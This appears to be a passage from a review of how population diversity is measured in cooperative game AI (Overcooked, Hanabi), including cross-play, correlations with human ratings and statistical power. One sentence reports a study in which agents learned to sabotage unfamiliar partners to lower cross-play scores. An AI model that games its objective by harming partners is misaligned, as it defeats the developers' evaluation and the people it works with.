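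Random partners may still be useful in training. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse without its early snapshots, the earliest of which were untrained networks. But a developer who reports only population entropy cannot tell whether a high score comes from five partners that cook differently or five that all act randomly. Reporting the differences between partners separately from the randomness of each partner requires no extra data, since both are calculated from the same recorded actions.

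Siu and colleagues instead measured the entropy of a single agent's actions across many games. They counted how often each Hanabi agent used each of 20 actions, regardless of the situation. A completely predictable agent can still score high on this measure. Left, for instance, picks up an onion once per trip and goes left twice, which gives 0.92 bits. The agent that played at random had the highest entropy in their study, 2.91, and the other seven agents tested with people ranged from 2.56 to 2.82. Siu and colleagues considered measuring differences between agents but decided against it because they would have had to compare every pair or choose a reference agent. Their results on action diversity therefore describe the habits of the agent that people play with and are not evidence about the population it trained with.

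### Comparing outcomes and best responses

A developer who doesn't care about routes can compare what partners accomplish. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, choose a list of events, such as putting an onion in a pot, and count how often each agent brings them about. The counts for agent i form a list θᵢ. They then build a behaviour-similarity matrix K and take its determinant:

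Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and diversity = det(K)

For two agents, the determinant is (θ₁·θ₁)(θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)², where the dot means multiplying the matching counts in two lists and adding the products. This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists span. It is zero when the agents do the same things in the same proportions.

If the events are "delivers onions" and "delivers dishes", scaled so that a full round of either counts as 1, then Left and Right are both (1, 0) and Dish is (0, 1). Left and Right score 1 × 1 − 1² = 0, and Left and Dish score 1 × 1 − 0² = 1. The ranking is now sensible, but only because of the choice of events. Adding "passes on the left" and "passes on the right" to the list changes Left to (1, 0, 1, 0), Right to (1, 0, 0, 1) and Dish to (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs then score 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

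A determinant also drops to zero if any member of the population duplicates another. With the two-event list, Left and Dish score 1, but adding Right lowers the score to 0, even though Left and Dish are still in the population. The same happens to any population with more members than there are events. Unless the developer rescales the counts, a cook who works twice as fast quadruples the score, so skill can be mistaken for diversity. The determinant is best suited to choosing among groups of the same size. Wang and colleagues use it this way to pick a fixed number of test partners from a large pool of candidates.

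They noticed, however, that quite different partners can call for the same best response. They therefore defined Best-Response Diversity, which applies the same determinant to the best responses:

BR-Div(π₁, …, πₙ) = det(K), with θᵢ counted from the best response to πᵢ while it plays with πᵢ

The best responses to Left and Right both deliver dishes, so this pair scores 0. The best response to Dish delivers onions, so Left and Dish score 1. This method requires an extra training run for every partner, and the result depends on which best response that run finds, because there may be several. If the list of events includes routes, the score will again count an irrelevant difference when two dish-carrying teammates happen to take different sides.

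Partners that share a best response are not always redundant. Lupu and colleagues tested their diversity bonus in a game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. The first column scores 1 point with either of the first two rows, while each of eight other columns scores 1 point with a single row. They trained 50 populations, each with two partners and a shared best response. The bonus pushed training towards the first column because the two partners had to differ while the same teammate did well with both. Separately trained best responses then matched each other reliably, but without the bonus they did only slightly better than chance. A population that plays the first two rows would have a Best-Response Diversity of zero, yet it led the agent to the one convention that tolerates some variation in a partner.

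Wang and colleagues also define a score for the finished agent, Best-Response Proximity, which compares its result with the best that anyone could achieve with the same partner:

BR-Prox = average over partners of J(agent, partner) / J(best response to partner, partner)

J is the expected score. If an agent earns 80 of 100 possible points with a strong partner and 36 of 40 with a weak one, its ratios are 0.8 and 0.9. Its average score of 58 points would not show that it earned a larger share of the possible points with the weak partner. To limit the influence of extreme results, Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the ratios. They also compare the resulting rankings with rankings from games with people.

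### Low cross-play as a sign of different strategies

Cross-play can serve as a diversity score without a list of events. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses a standard definition, under which two policies have compatible conventions if they score at least as much together as each does in self-play. A simple measure of incompatibility is the loss:

cross-play loss = self-play score − cross-play score

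In the invented kitchen, each partner and its teammate count as one policy that covers both jobs. If Left and Right swap teammates, each team still delivers five soups, so the loss is 0. If Left and Dish swap, one team handles only onions and the other only dishes, so both lose all five soups.

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) proves that incompatible policies cannot be similar, which justifies using low cross-play as a sign of diversity. Different policies can still be compatible, as Left and Right are, and the score does not count such differences. This is usually welcome, but it can also make the score overlook partners who deserve attention. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) criticises such measures as poorly justified and shows that training for incompatibility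 can fail to discover some teammates. For example, a cook who mostly carries onions but sometimes fetches a dish might deliver four soups with Left's teammate and five with a specially trained one. Because the difference is only one soup, the cook adds little to the score, even though an agent would have to learn something new to get the fifth.

A low cross-play score can also come from agents that have learned to sabotage unfamiliar partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that in a small Overcooked kitchen, only agents with an incentive to sabotage got low cross-play scores, and concluded that the kitchen allows very little genuine diversity.

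The table gives the scores for three pairs of partners, averaged over the three decisions where the score applies to single actions.

| Score | Left and Right | Left and Dish | Two Wanderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action variation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, per decision | 0.67 bits | 0.33 bits | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, whole trajectory | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Population entropy | 0.67 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits |
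| Determinant, counting deliveries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best-Response Diversity, counting deliveries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-play loss | 0 soups | 5 soups | 0 soups |

### Diversity and performance in four games

McKee and colleagues used four games to test whether agents from more diverse populations play better. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby, so picking too many hurts the group. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In the study's version of Overcooked, two cooks make tomato soup. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete.

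The researchers trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents in each game, plus populations of 16 in Capture the Flag, without any diversity bonus. The members of a population learned by playing with each other and with copies of themselves. The researchers then mixed agents from different populations and recorded how well the agents did. Performance in the table is the average reward, except in Capture the Flag, where it is an Elo rating, a measure of skill based on wins and losses.

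| Game | Action variation, 2 agents | Action variation, 8 agents | Performance, trained alone | Performance, population of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.20 | 0.49 | 191.6 | 184.2 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.08 | 0.18 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.15 | 0.54 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
| Capture the Flag | 0.19 | 0.44 | 751 | 1123 |

Expected action variation rose with population size in all four games. The score is an average over pairs of agents, so if every agent had trained separately, a larger population would not change it on average. A likely reason for the rise is that two agents that constantly meet become similar, while agents in a larger group meet each other agent less often.

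Performance improved only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. Low diversity might explain the lack of improvement in Traffic Navigation, but agents in HarvestPatch did not improve either, even though their action variation was higher (0.49) than in Capture the Flag (0.44). Perhaps the best way to pick apples depends little on how the others move. Evidently, a level of action variation that accompanies improvement in one game does not guarantee improvement in another.

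Even in Overcooked, most of the gain came from adding a second agent. The average reward was 199.5 with one agent, 263.6 with two, and 302.9 with eight. The difference between two agents and eight was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), although action variation more than tripled from two agents to eight. In Capture the Flag, the rating kept rising, but going from 8 agents to 16 added only 22 points.

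The results for HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation come from five training runs per population size, against 20 for Overcooked. Five runs are enough to detect a gain like the 52 per cent in Overcooked, but could easily miss one of 10 or 15 per cent. Diversity changed with population size, but larger populations also used more computing power in total, because each agent had the same amount of training. The experiment by McKee and colleagues therefore links larger populations to better play in two games, but does not show that diversity was responsible.

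To check that the score responds to a known source of variety, the researchers gave the four members of some HarvestPatch populations different degrees of concern for how rewards were shared. Action variation was 0.37 in these populations, against 0.30 in populations whose members all had the same degree of concern or none.

Variety in the game itself had a more consistent effect. In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues trained single agents on between one and 10,000 levels, and in all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on unfamiliar ones. In Overcooked, agents trained in one kitchen averaged 0.4 points in new kitchens, while agents trained in 10,000 averaged 274. With the same increase in training kitchens, the average score in familiar kitchens fell from 360 to 284. A population-diversity score doesn't measure this adaptability, so a developer whose users will meet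 new kitchens has to test for it separately.

Wang and colleagues found that results within Overcooked similarly depend on the task. Larger populations clearly helped only in kitchens with several recipes, where there are more ways to divide the work. In two of the commonly used kitchens, even self-play agents did well, and test scores barely differed between training methods.

### The four links between diversity and human judgment

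None of the formulas contains any information about people. Treating a diversity score as a sign of a good partner relies on a chain of four claims:

1. A more varied population covers more of what people do.
2. Training with that population produces a more adaptable agent.
3. The more adaptable agent scores better with people.
4. People value the agent that scores better.

The chain can be weak even if each claim in it is mostly true. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.7, and each stage depended only on the one before it, the diversity score would correlate with people's judgments at just 0.24 (0.7⁴). If the developer compares only the diversity score with people's judgments and finds no correlation, they won't know which link failed. If they do find one, it may have another cause, for example that the most diverse populations also had the most training.

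Zhao and colleagues relied on the claim about coverage when they designed their bonus. They prove that an agent's score with a person has a guaranteed minimum if some partner in the population plays closely enough like that person. The proof assumes that such a partner exists, and checking this requires recordings of people. A developer could find the nearest partner for each recorded player and report the share of players who have a close match. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in the invented kitchen carry onions, 30 per cent fetch dishes and 10 per cent switch between jobs. Left and Right together cover 60 per cent of these people, while Left and Dish cover 90 per cent with half the action variation.

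To test the claim about adaptability, researchers need populations that differ in diversity but match in size, skill and training time. They then train an agent with each population and test it with partners made by another method. Szot and colleagues came close to this in a simulated home where two robots set a table. With their diversity objective, the trained robot completed the task in 75 per cent of attempts with partners from its own population and 46 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Without the part of the objective that made partners recognisable, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, so a test with only familiar partners would not have shown the benefit.

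In Hanabi, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a pool of such agents scored about the same, 23.66, but adding the diversity bonus raised the average to 24.09. This is a less demanding test, because the cross-play partners were trained with the same method.

Even in tests without people, a success rate may not reveal that a robot is a poor partner. In the table-setting task, robots produced by one older method finished the job with 30 per cent of unfamiliar partners, but took 13 per cent more steps than a robot working alone.

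Only games with people can test the third claim, and a trial in which one training method beats another is not enough. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the agent trained with the entropy bonus had the best average score with people across five kitchens, but their method also made the agent practise more with partners it found difficult. In tests with a human proxy, the method worked best with both features, so the advantage with people cannot be credited to diversity alone. A proper test would use the same method to train agents with several populations that differ in diversity, then check whether agents trained with more diverse populations score higher with people.

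The last claim has already failed in the target game, where people liked the highest-scoring agent least when targets were scarce. For the six Overcooked agents, the developer can compare each agent's average score when playing with people to the value it received from their choices. The cooperativity scale from Attig and colleagues could help explain any mismatch. Comparing agents that score about the same is most informative, because a clear preference between them must come from something the score doesn't measure.

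## Testing whether the metric agrees with human judgments

If a training metric and human ratings both reflect how good a partner an agent is, agents that score higher on the metric should tend to get higher ratings. Psychologists call such agreement convergent evidence, and AI developers seldom have it. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), cross-play with simulated partners is the field's standard substitute for performance with people, but researchers rarely check its rankings against real people.

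### How to run the test

The developer first chooses agents whose scores on the metric differ widely, since a metric cannot distinguish agents that score the same. Every agent should be good enough to be a serious candidate, because a very bad agent would come last on almost any metric and in almost anyone's opinion, and that alone can produce a high correlation.

Next, before anyone plays, the developer settles the metric's formula, the kitchens and how to average across them. The developer then randomly chooses which agents people play with and in what order, and doesn't tell them which agent is which. Siu and colleagues called their Hanabi agents the "first bot" and the "second bot", and Wang and colleagues gave their Overcooked agents hats of different colours.

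The last step is to compare the two sets of numbers. Researchers who check automatic scores for generated text against human ratings face the same task, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out two ways to do it. The first averages each system's ratings and then correlates across systems:

r_sys = C(X̄, Ȳ)

The first method calculates the correlation coefficient C between X̄, which lists the average human rating of each system, and Ȳ, which lists the metric's values. The second method calculates a separate correlation for each text sample and averages the results. With AI partners, a person takes the place of a text sample, so the second method measures how well, on average, the metric predicts each person's ranking of the agents they met. A developer who will release one agent to everybody needs the first method, with agents in place of systems.

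*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out that the correlation is only an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. One way to get the interval is bootstrapping. Thousands of times, a program draws people and agents at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95 per cent of these correlations form the interval. Redrawing only the people shows how much the correlation might change if other people had rated the same agents. To learn about untested agents, the developer has to redraw the agents as well.

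These intervals can be wide. For ROUGE-2, a common automatic score for summaries, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.84 on one standard dataset, so the score could be useless or very good.

### Eight Hanabi agents and 241 people

Siu and colleagues had reason to doubt that people simply want the highest score. In 2021, the same group had 29 people play three Hanabi games with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions, and three with an agent trained with Other-Play. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. One player scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Experienced players were especially critical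 of the Other-Play agent, while novices rated the two about equally.

That experiment could not show which quality of SmartBot people liked. The two agents differ in many ways, and any metric that is higher for SmartBot would correlate perfectly with the preference, because a correlation across only two agents is always 1 or −1.

For the 2025 experiment, Siu and colleagues gathered publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play 125 games, and calculated ten metrics from these games without involving people. They then picked eight agents that covered a wide range of values:

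- RandomBot makes any legal move at random.
- SmartBot and HolmesBot follow handwritten rules.
- OP+Aux trained with Other-Play, and AP+Aux with a method that rewards diverse behaviour.
- OBL1, OBL2 and OBL4 come from off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid private conventions. OBL1 relies on the literal content of hints, and each higher level assumes a partner from the level below.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and then four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. After each set of four games, participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered teamwork, trust, predictability, whether the participant and the agent understood each other's intentions, and how well the team would do in the future. The teamwork rating is the sum of these responses and ranges from 0 to 35.

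As expected, RandomBot got the lowest ratings. The OBL agents got some of the highest. The table shows how each metric correlated with the teamwork rating.

| Metric | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play with agents trained the same way | – | 0.234 |
| Cross-play with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 |
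| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Entropy of action-and-response pairs | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Context independence | −0.028 | −0.218 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |

Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the next player's move. Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike both too little and too much of it, so they fitted an upside-down U-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Context independence is high when an action has the same meaning in every situation.

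Siu and colleagues conclude that several metrics computed without human players predict people's rating of an agent better than the score those people achieve with it. They also find no significant correlation between the rating and cross-play with unrelated agents once RandomBot is excluded. No metric predicts the ratings strongly, even in a game as restricted as Hanabi, so they think it unlikely that anyone will find a general-purpose reward for training collaborative agents.

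### One agent can change the sign

RandomBot has the highest action entropy of the eight agents and the lowest rating. Leaving it out changes the correlation between entropy and rating from slightly negative to moderately positive. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns about such outliers in research on generated text, where a single very good or very bad system can greatly inflate a correlation.

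The correlations that include RandomBot are relevant only to screening out terrible agents. The correlations without RandomBot are the ones to use for choosing among competent agents, and excluding it lowers the correlation for cross-play with unrelated agents from 0.370 to 0.047.

The share of agent pairs in which the metric picks the better agent is easier to interpret than a correlation, but an outlier inflates it too. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and seven of those include the outlier, RandomBot. A metric that ranks those seven pairs correctly and performs at chance on the other 21 will be correct in about 63 per cent of pairs.

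Even without RandomBot, a few similar agents may account for the result. Of the remaining seven agents, the three OBL agents have the highest action entropies. People may have liked them for their varied play, as Siu and colleagues suggest, or because they lack private conventions. Three versions of one method are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Several of the metrics are also correlated, which makes it harder to credit any one of them.

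The results for bad moves need similar care. Siu and colleagues write that a 1 per cent increase in discarding playable cards causes a 9-point drop in the rating. But the seven agents made this mistake on only about 0 to 0.5 per cent of turns, so the 9-point figure extrapolates to twice the range observed. They also did not vary this mistake separately from everything else about the agents.

Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a partner's move seemed questionable. When participants pressed it after an agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable 43 per cent of the time. Such moves made up about 1 per cent of turns or less when the agents played with each other. This evidence compares individual moves, so it is not limited by the sample of only eight agents.

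### Hundreds of ratings do not make hundreds of agents

The three agents in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* averaged 355.7, 370.4 and 476.0 points with people, and 10, 8 and 48 people respectively ranked them first. Scores and first choices correlate at 0.99, but with only three agents, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). The two lower-scoring agents are also in the opposite order by first choices. More participants would measure the popularity of these agents more precisely, but the correlation would still rest on three agents.

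Studies often compare three partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compares three types of agent, and participants in Attig and colleagues' Hanabi study played with three partners, one of them human. Such studies can show which agent people prefer, but three partners are too few to validate a metric.

The same problem affects the Hanabi correlations. The 241 participants each rated two agents, giving 482 ratings. Siu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.060 for the correlation of −0.086, which is what 482 independent ratings would give. But a metric such as action entropy has one value per agent, so it has only eight values. On average, about 60 people rated each agent. Their ratings show how much people like that agent, but not whether they would like another agent with the same entropy.

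*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) shows that agreement between automatic scores and human ratings depends on whether sentences or whole systems are compared. Across sentences, every correlation was statistically significant but fairly low. With so many sentences, even a weak correlation easily reaches significance. Across whole systems, only one correlation was significant, at 0.73.

### Why a perfect metric can have a low correlation

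Using individual ratings makes the p-values too small, but also makes the correlations too low. Suppose three agents have average ratings of 14, 18 and 22. Two people rate each agent, one 8 points above its average and the other 8 points below. A metric that gives the agents 1, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with the averages, but only 0.38 with the six individual ratings.

The metric has the same value for everyone who plays with an agent, so it cannot explain why they disagree. This puts a ceiling on the correlation:

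r with individual ratings = r with agents' averages × √(variance between agents / total variance)

In the example, the variance between the agents' averages is 10.7 and the variance among people who rated the same agent is 64. Differences between agents account for one seventh of the total variance, and the square root of one seventh is 0.38.

Siu and colleagues do not report how much of the variance in ratings lay between agents, but the ceiling must be at least 0.332, because instantaneous coordination, which also has one value per agent, reached that correlation without RandomBot. If the ceiling is exactly 0.332, action entropy's correlation of 0.301 with individual ratings corresponds to a correlation of 0.91 with the agents' average ratings. If the ceiling is higher, the correlation with the averages is lower. A "weak-to-moderate" correlation with individual ratings is thus compatible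 with a very strong one across agents, and it is no reason to give up on finding a better reward.

A useless metric could easily have passed the test. Siu and colleagues made their significance threshold stricter to allow for 18 tests, but with the roughly 410 ratings that remain without RandomBot, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough to pass. With a ceiling of 0.332, a metric needs a correlation of only 0.44 with the seven averages, positive or negative, to reach that level. Seven arbitrary numbers would do so about a third of the time, and more often if the ceiling is higher.

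The result for cross-play with unrelated agents is also uncertain. A correlation of 0.047 corresponds to at most 0.14 across the seven agents, for which the standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.68 to 0.81. The experiment therefore does not show whether cross-play predicts people's ratings of Hanabi agents in general. Siu and colleagues add that the score depends on which other agents are in the pool, so another pool could have produced a different correlation.

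Their experiment does refute the stronger assumption that people always prefer the agent with better cross-play. OP+Aux and AP+Aux had the highest cross-play scores with unrelated agents, 16.4 and 16.1 points, but people rated them below the OBL agents, whose cross-play scores were between 12.5 and 14.8. A few agents are enough for a counterexample like this, as long as enough people have rated them.

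### Unreliable measures

The ceiling exists because unreliable measures lower a correlation, an effect called attenuation. In the example, a single rating has a reliability of one seventh because only that share of the variance lies between agents. Averaging 60 ratings per agent raises the reliability to 0.91 and the ceiling from 0.38 to 0.95. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the true correlation, but the confidence interval must also be divided by the ceiling, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more certain.

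Siu and colleagues write that it is better to know an agent's average score with other AI than its average score with people, but they did not test the average score with people as a predictor of ratings. They correlated each person's rating with that person's own score, which depends on a handful of games, the luck of the cards and the person's skill. The AI-only metrics were averages over many games and had much less noise. Because noise weakens correlations, the score with people may be a better predictor than their results suggest. On the other hand, a person's own score can help explain why two people disagree about the same agent, which an AI-only metric cannot do. A fair comparison would average each agent's scores with people and correlate those averages with the agents' average ratings.

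The figures behind the claim also come from different sets of agents. Self-play's figure is higher than the human score's only when RandomBot is included (0.447 against 0.350). Without RandomBot, it is lower (0.168 against 0.203). Cross-play with agents trained the same way has a figure of 0.234, but this metric exists only for the five trained agents, while the human score's 0.203 covers seven.

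A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more agents and more ratings of each. The next table shows this tradeoff for a budget of 480 ratings, assuming that the ratings are independent, the true correlation is 0.6, and agents account for one seventh of the variance, as in the example.

| Agents | Ratings per agent | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation | Typical 95% interval |
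|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | −0.22 to 0.91 |
| 24 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| 48 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.22 to 0.67 |

With eight agents, the developer measures each one accurately but cannot tell whether the metric agrees with human judgments at all. Spreading the same number of ratings over 24 agents makes each agent's average noisier and slightly lowers the expected correlation, but the interval around the correlation no longer includes zero. Even with 48 agents, the developer still has considerable doubt about how strong the agreement is.

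### Ranking training methods in Overcooked

Wang and colleagues tested whether training methods rank in the same order with simulated partners as with people. In the experiment, 145 people played with seven agents in each of two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. For five of the seven training methods, the paper compares the ranking by average score with people to the rankings from three kinds of simulated partner.

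Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement here, using positions in a ranking and ignoring the distances between them. The table shows how the five methods ranked in Coordination Ring with people and with the partners from the ZSC-Eval toolkit.

| Training method | Rank with people | Rank with ZSC-Eval partners | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy population | 1 | 1 | 0 |
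| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperative Open-Ended Learning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n methods and a difference in rank of d for each, the coefficient is

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90

A permutation test shows how often chance would produce such close agreement. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the human ranking exactly, and four others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours. Only these five orders reach a rank correlation of 0.90, so the one-sided p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. If equally strong negative correlations would also have counted as a relation, the p-value doubles to 0.083.

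Self-play came last in every ranking, much as RandomBot did in Hanabi. The last two columns of the next table show the coefficients recalculated without self-play.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Ring, no self-play method | Circuit, no self-play method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy agents | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
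| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

The ZSC-Eval partners did best overall, and their perfect match with the human ranking in Counter Circuit has a one-sided p-value of 1/120. In Coordination Ring, however, they produced the same ranking as the human proxy agents, so the evidence that they improve on human proxies comes only from Counter Circuit. Using self-play partners for testing looks risky because they ranked the four better methods almost backwards in Counter Circuit, though with only four methods this too could be chance.

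All of these coefficients concern game scores, so they are evidence that simulated partners can predict how well an agent will score with people, not whether people will like it. Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the agents by how well they cooperated. In an appendix, they describe these subjective rankings as consistent with the rankings by score, but they show the two only in separate charts and give no coefficient. Some agreement was likely anyway, because the instructions told participants to rank the agents by performance and the score was on the screen.

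### The effect of how scores are averaged

A more recent Overcooked experiment lets us check cross-play directly. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose creating varied training partners by penalising them for entering particular states of the game. Forty people each played 35 one-minute rounds, covering seven training methods in five kitchens, without being told which method had trained their partner.

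Kang and colleagues report cross-play scores for every kitchen and, for six of the methods, the average number of soups delivered with people. The table shows two averages of the cross-play scores. The plain average uses the raw scores, and the scaled average first divides each score by the score a self-play agent gets with a copy of itself in the same kitchen, as Kang and colleagues do for their results with people.

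| Training method | Cross-play, plain average | Cross-play, scaled average | Soups per round with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 278.6 | 99.2% | 2.9 |
| E3T (partners mixed with random moves) | 126.4 | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 107.6 | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 223.8 | 76.2% | 1.4 |
| GAMMA (partners from a generative model) | 153.4 | 56.1% | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 42.7% | 1.2 |

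The rank correlation with soups delivered is 0.03 for the plain average and 0.52 for the scaled one. The difference comes mainly from one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone and self-play agents score 499 points in cross-play. In a plain average, that high score offsets their failure in almost every other kitchen. Someone who tried both versions and reported only the better one could claim moderate agreement when the other version shows almost none. The developer should therefore choose the calculation before seeing any human data.

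Neither coefficient is close to 0.83, the minimum for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 with six methods. Both also depend heavily on state blocking, the method that ranked first on every measure, and fall to −0.72 and 0.15 when it is excluded. In this experiment, cross-play identified the best method but was of little help in ranking the others.

Kang and colleagues drew their agents from five training runs per method, so reporting each run separately would give results for 30 agents instead of six averages. Runs of the same method resemble each other and are not fully independent, but they would show whether cross-play scores can identify the better of two agents trained the same way.

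*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a planned study in which 100 people will each play alone and with four types of agent. The statistical model gives each person their own baseline, which removes differences in skill. But four types can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the cross-play ranking and the ranking from people would have a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. If the ten planned instances of each type are separately trained agents, analysing them individually would make the test far more informative.

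### Testing the diversity score with more populations

The developer with six Overcooked agents has the same difficulty. If the true correlation between the population-diversity score and people's choices is 0.6, a test with six agents will detect it only about a quarter of the time. Training several agents with each population would average out differences between training runs, but agents trained with the same population share a diversity score, so the developer needs more populations to have more than six scores to compare.

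Suppose the developer trains 24 populations and one agent with each. The 300 participants still compare two agents each, so each agent takes part in 25 comparisons instead of 100, and the standard error of its win rate doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. This design tests the metric much better than one with fewer agents, although it is a poor way to find the most popular agent.

The developer should also decide in advance what result would be good enough. If the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.77, the diversity score is probably better than nothing, so it may be reasonable to use it to decide which agents to test with people first. It would not justify skipping those tests, because if the correlation is only 0.16, using the score to choose among good agents would be little better than choosing at random.

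## Checking that the metric is not measuring something else

Even if the 24 new populations show a clear correlation between the diversity score and people's choices, the developer still doesn't know what the score measures. Populations that trained for longer may be more varied and also produce more skilful agents, and people may simply like skilful agents. In that case, the existing self-play score would predict their choices just as well. The developer can check for this by collecting discriminant evidence, which means looking at correlations that should be low.

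Psychologists have long had tests that correlated with measures of the wrong trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) discusses a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three parts of the test (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental alertness test that used a different kind of task. The data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was separate from general mental alertness.

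### A matrix with two constructs and two methods

Two measures can correlate because they share a construct or because they share a method. A method is anything a measure could have in common with measures of quite different things, such as the person who gives the ratings. To separate the two explanations, Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and putting every correlation in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is their word for a construct).

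The matrix below uses invented data for 24 agents. It compares two constructs, partner quality and task skill, each measured by a computed score and a human rating. The diversity score measures the population each agent trained with, and the developer hopes it reflects partner quality.

| | Diversity score | Self-play score | Partner rating | Skill rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score (quality, computed) | (0.95) | | | |
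| Self-play score (skill, computed) | 0.60 | (0.98) | | |
| Partner rating (quality, human) | 0.45 | 0.50 | (0.90) | |
| Skill rating (skill, human) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The other six cells are correlations between different measures:

- Diversity score and partner rating, 0.45: same construct, different methods. This is the convergent evidence, and a developer who tested only the diversity score would see nothing else.
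- Self-play score and skill rating, 0.65: the convergent evidence for skill.
- Self-play score and partner rating, 0.50: nothing in common, neither construct nor method. The correlation should be lower than 0.45, but it is higher, so self-play predicts who makes a good partner better than diversity does.
- Diversity score and skill rating, 0.40: nothing in common here either, and the correlation is almost as high as the convergent one.
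- Diversity score and self-play score, 0.60: different constructs, same method. Both numbers come from simulated games, so a quirk of the simulator can affect both.
- Partner rating and skill rating, 0.70: different constructs, same method. People who like an agent may rate everything about it highly, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. First, the convergent correlation should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, it should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither a construct nor a method. Third, it should be higher than the correlations between measures of different constructs that use the same method. Fourth, the constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them, which takes at least three constructs to check. The diversity score meets the first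 condition and fails the second and third.

Measures often fail the third requirement because the measurement method can strongly influence the scores. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

A human study can collect the fourth measure with one extra question. Siu and colleagues asked their Hanabi players whether "The bot is playing well" and left the answers out of the teamwork rating. Those answers could serve as a skill rating.

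Researchers still use these conditions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, measured six personality facets of simulated users with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and free-form answers. In 63 to 75 per cent of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same facet from different methods agreed more closely than scores for different facets. Answering everything in the same way would not produce that difference. But one model gave all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some of the agreement may come from the model rather than from the simulated person.

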